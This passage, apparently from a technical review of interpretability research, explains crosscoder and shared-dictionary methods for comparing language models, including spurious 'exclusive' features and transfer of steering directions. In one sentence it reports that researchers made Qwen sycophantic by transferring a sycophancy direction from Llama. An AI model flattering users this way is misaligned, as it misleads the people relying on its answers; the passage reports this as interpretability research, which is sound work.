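They also trained simple classifiers in the shared space, using the four original models, to detect properties such as toxicity and refusal. Without retraining, the classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.959 on OLMo, compared with 0.966 on the original models. However, OLMo's vectors have 4,096 dimensions and the shared space has only 3,072. Mapping OLMo's normalised activations into the space and back lost 27% of their variance. A feature in the lost part could not be compared, however well the classifiers worked.

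### Features that look unique to one model

Joint dictionaries can also exaggerate differences between models. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) compared a base model with a fine-tuned version of it. The features the crosscoder assigned to only one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many of these single-model features responded to unrelated things.

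They attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. Suppose a feature lowers one model's reconstruction error by 5 and adds 3 to the sparsity penalty, for a net gain of 2. If it helps both models equally, both numbers double and the net gain is 4. Training therefore favours shared features when places are scarce, and a feature that helps only one model has to be active on more inputs to get one. In simulations, exclusive features were unusually active when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 places for 450.

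The two models also had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones responded to similar text. This may be because both models have the same concepts but activate them in slightly different contexts. In another simulation, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave two models shared features that were rarely active in both at the same time, and the crosscoder recorded each one as two exclusive features. Counting exclusive features would then give two differences instead of one partly shared concept.

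A small sample can also make shared features look specific to one model. In *SharedSAE*, 1,397 features seemed to belong to a single model when the team checked 20,000 tokens. With 100,000 tokens, only 305 of them still did. Another 497 turned out to be shared, and the rest were too rare to classify.

The team then took 66 of the apparently exclusive features with the weakest evidence of sharing and examined the encoders' responses before any features were selected. Only 24 responded in a single model, and 21 of these belonged to Gemma, the model with the most extreme vector lengths. These 24 make up 0.07% of the dictionary, but that figure is weak evidence of how many unique features the models have, because the training gives such features almost no chance to develop.

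*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* addresses this bias by reserving part of the dictionary for each model and sharing the rest. In each reserved part, it sets the other model's decoder weights to exactly zero. In simulations, this method recovered more of the features truly exclusive to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually also mislabelled more shared features as exclusive.

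When applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with 5% of the features exclusive, the method found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering with each feature strongly changed its own model's answers. When the researchers transferred each feature to the other model through a linear map, it had almost no effect. A poor map could also explain this, but at least some directions do transfer between these two models. When the researchers used the dictionary's shared features to carry a direction for sycophancy from Llama to Qwen, Qwen became sycophantic.

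The search is less reliable for finer differences. In five runs that varied the seed or the size of the exclusive part, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature four times. Narrower features, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three. Most features in the exclusive parts did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and Anthropic warns that a single comparison can produce thousands of supposedly unique features. The researchers use "exclusive" to mean only that the other model has no linearly corresponding direction, so Llama may well encode information about the Communist Party's positions even though the feature is exclusive to Qwen.

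Reserving places for features exclusive to one model builds in difference, which is the opposite of the built-in-agreement problem. A dictionary of 131,072 features with 5% reserved will contain several thousand exclusive places even if the two models are identical, though training may leave some of them unused. Running the same procedure on two models that differ only in their random seed would show how many convincing "unique" features arise by chance.
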